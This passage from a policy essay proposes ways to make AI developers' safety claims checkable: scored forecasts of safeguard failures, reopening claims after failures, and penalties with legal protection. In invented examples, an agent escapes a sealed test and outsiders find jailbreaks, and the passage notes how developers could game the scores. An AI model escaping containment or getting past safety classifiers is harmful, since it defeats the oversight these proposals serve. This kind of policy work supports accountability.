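Developers would still be tempted to choose the milder grade, but if they had to publish both grades, they would gain less from doing so than companies do in finance. They should also have to say how thoroughly they searched for deficiencies. Auditors are not allowed to report that they found no significant deficiencies, because an audit is not designed to find them all. A developer that lists none without having searched would mislead readers in the same way.

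Under PCAOB's *AS 6115*, a company that has repaired a material weakness can ask its auditor for a separate, dated report on whether the weakness still exists. An AI developer could likewise ask an examiner to confirm a repair without waiting for the next general report.

### Scored forecasts

A developer can build a track record faster by making claims that can soon be checked. Before each six-month period, it could state the probability of each of several precisely defined failures, and someone else could score the forecasts when the period ends. This idea is borrowed from weather forecasting and is not part of the proposals described above.

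The usual measure is the Brier score. For each forecast, the scorer subtracts the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the stated probability and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. Here are three invented forecasts.

| Failure within six months | Stated probability | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier is off for more than a day on any product | 10% | No | (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 |
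| An outsider finds a jailbreak that works on most of the private test set | 60% | Yes | (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| An agent reaches the internet from a sealed test | 5% | Yes | (0.05 − 1)² = 0.90 |

The developer's average score is about 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. Nearly all of that score comes from its confident forecast that agents would stay inside the test. Three forecasts are far too few to judge a developer, but a few dozen would begin to show whether events it calls 5% likely happen about 5% of the time.

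A safety team minimizes its expected Brier score by reporting the probability it believes. Suppose the team thinks an escape is 30% likely. Its expected squared error is 0.21 if it reports 30%, but 0.27 if it reports 5% to reassure the public.

The method works poorly for very rare events. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 1% has an expected error of 0.0099 and one who says 0% has an expected error of 0.0100, so it would take an enormous number of forecasts to tell them apart. The forecasts should therefore concern failures that happen fairly often, such as outages and newly found jailbreaks, though skill at predicting these may not extend to catastrophes.

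A developer could also improve its score by failing to notice what went wrong. If nobody had discovered the escape in the example, the score would have been 0.06 instead of 0.36. An outside examiner with access to the logs should therefore determine what happened. The examiner should also choose some of the questions, or a developer could fill the list with events it knows won't occur.

### Reopening a claim after a failure

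Developers already correct their documents in public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a dated list of changes, one of which lowers a test score from 70.7% to 70.6%. OpenAI (2026) keeps a similar list in its system card for GPT-6 Astra. But neither company is required to say, after every failure, whether its earlier safety claims were wrong.

A rule could require this within, say, 60 days of discovering a serious failure. The developer would list every current or past claim that bears on the failure and choose one of four answers:

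- The claim was wrong when the developer made it.
- The claim was right at first, but conditions changed.
- The failure is consistent with the claim.
- No claim covered the failure.

Anthropic would have given the first answer for its classifiers, since the gap was already open when it rated the risk "very low". OpenAI would apparently have had to give the last answer for the Hugging Face break-in. That answer would have drawn attention to the lack of any public claim about containment, though it would not have shown that OpenAI had said anything false.

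A developer might use the third answer as an excuse, so the claim has to be precise enough to test. If the developer claims that Model X's classifier misses at most 1% of attempts, one successful attempt doesn't contradict the claim. But if an examiner draws 100 fresh attempts from the private set and four succeed, the developer should withdraw it, because four or more successes would happen only about 2% of the time if the true miss rate were 1%.

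This rule would go further than accounting rules do. A company that restates its accounts admits that the old figures were wrong, but it has no duty to reassess its old report on controls. It must only consider whether its earlier statements to investors about those controls have become misleading. Researchers have had to match control reports with later restatements themselves. If AI developers linked each failure to their earlier claims, researchers would have much of the data they need to calculate how often a warning preceded a failure, though they would still need data on the safeguards that did not fail.

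### Penalties and protection

A developer that admits a weakness may suffer more than one that says nothing. Among companies that restated their accounts, those that had warned investors suffered more than those that hadn't. Suppose, for illustration, that admitting a weakness would cost a developer $2 million in lost business and legal fees, and that outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering it if the developer hides it. California's maximum penalty for one false statement is $1 million, so hiding the weakness has an expected cost of $100,000. A company that cared only about money would hide it unless the penalty exceeded $20 million.

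Regulators could raise the penalty, but this would work better alongside legal protection that lowers the cost of admitting the truth. If protection cut that cost to $500,000, a penalty of just over $5 million would be enough.

The protection would need limits. A sensible rule might bar regulators and plaintiffs from using a report as evidence that the developer knew of the weakness, but only if the developer reported the weakness promptly, before any outsider found it, and then kept to a repair plan. The developer would still be liable for any harm the weakness caused. It would lose the protection if it knowingly published a false claim or reported the same weakness year after year without fixing it.

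Another reason to state the amount of testing in the claim is that penalties for lying don't deter a developer from avoiding tests. If the law also sets a minimum amount of testing, a company that skips it can no longer safely report that it found no failures.

### Secrecy, gaming and lawsuits

A detailed claim could help attackers. If a developer announces that very long conversations get past its classifier, some people will soon try them. But most of the eight parts are harmless to publish, including the version, the number of attempts and the dates. Timm and colleagues published shortened examples of successful jailbreaks and sent the full versions privately to the developers concerned. AISI suggests sharing the full justification with relevant outsiders and publishing a version with redactions if necessary. For a weakness it hasn't fixed yet, a developer could publish only the grade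 and the date of discovery, then add a description after the fix. Under Samadi's scoring system, a developer can earn partial credit for explaining what it withheld and why.

Companies will also try to improve any score that people use to judge them. A classifier that blocked every question about biology would get a perfect result on dangerous requests but be useless to doctors. GovAI therefore recommends also reporting how often safeguards block harmless requests. xAI did something similar when it reported that Grok 4.6 completed 64.8% of routine biological tasks. Developers may also train on public tests, so Kaur wants independent bodies to keep some tests private and developers to register their plans and pass marks before testing. These precautions make scores harder to game, but a company can still put its best engineers on the safeguards it has to report and neglect the others.

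The fear of lawsuits has the best evidence behind it, because it is based on what happened to real companies. But Portland State University's *New Study Highlights Practical Implications of ASC 205-40 for Auditors* reports that people were less likely to blame an auditor for a bad outcome if the audit report had drawn attention to the relevant risk. This is weak reassurance for an AI developer's lawyers, because the study concerns blame for auditors, not legal action against the companies that disclosed the risk. A common format might help more. A list of weaknesses looks like an admission of fault when only one developer publishes it. If every developer had to publish one, a plaintiff would find it harder to argue that having known weaknesses was itself a sign of negligence, and a developer with an empty list would be expected to explain why.
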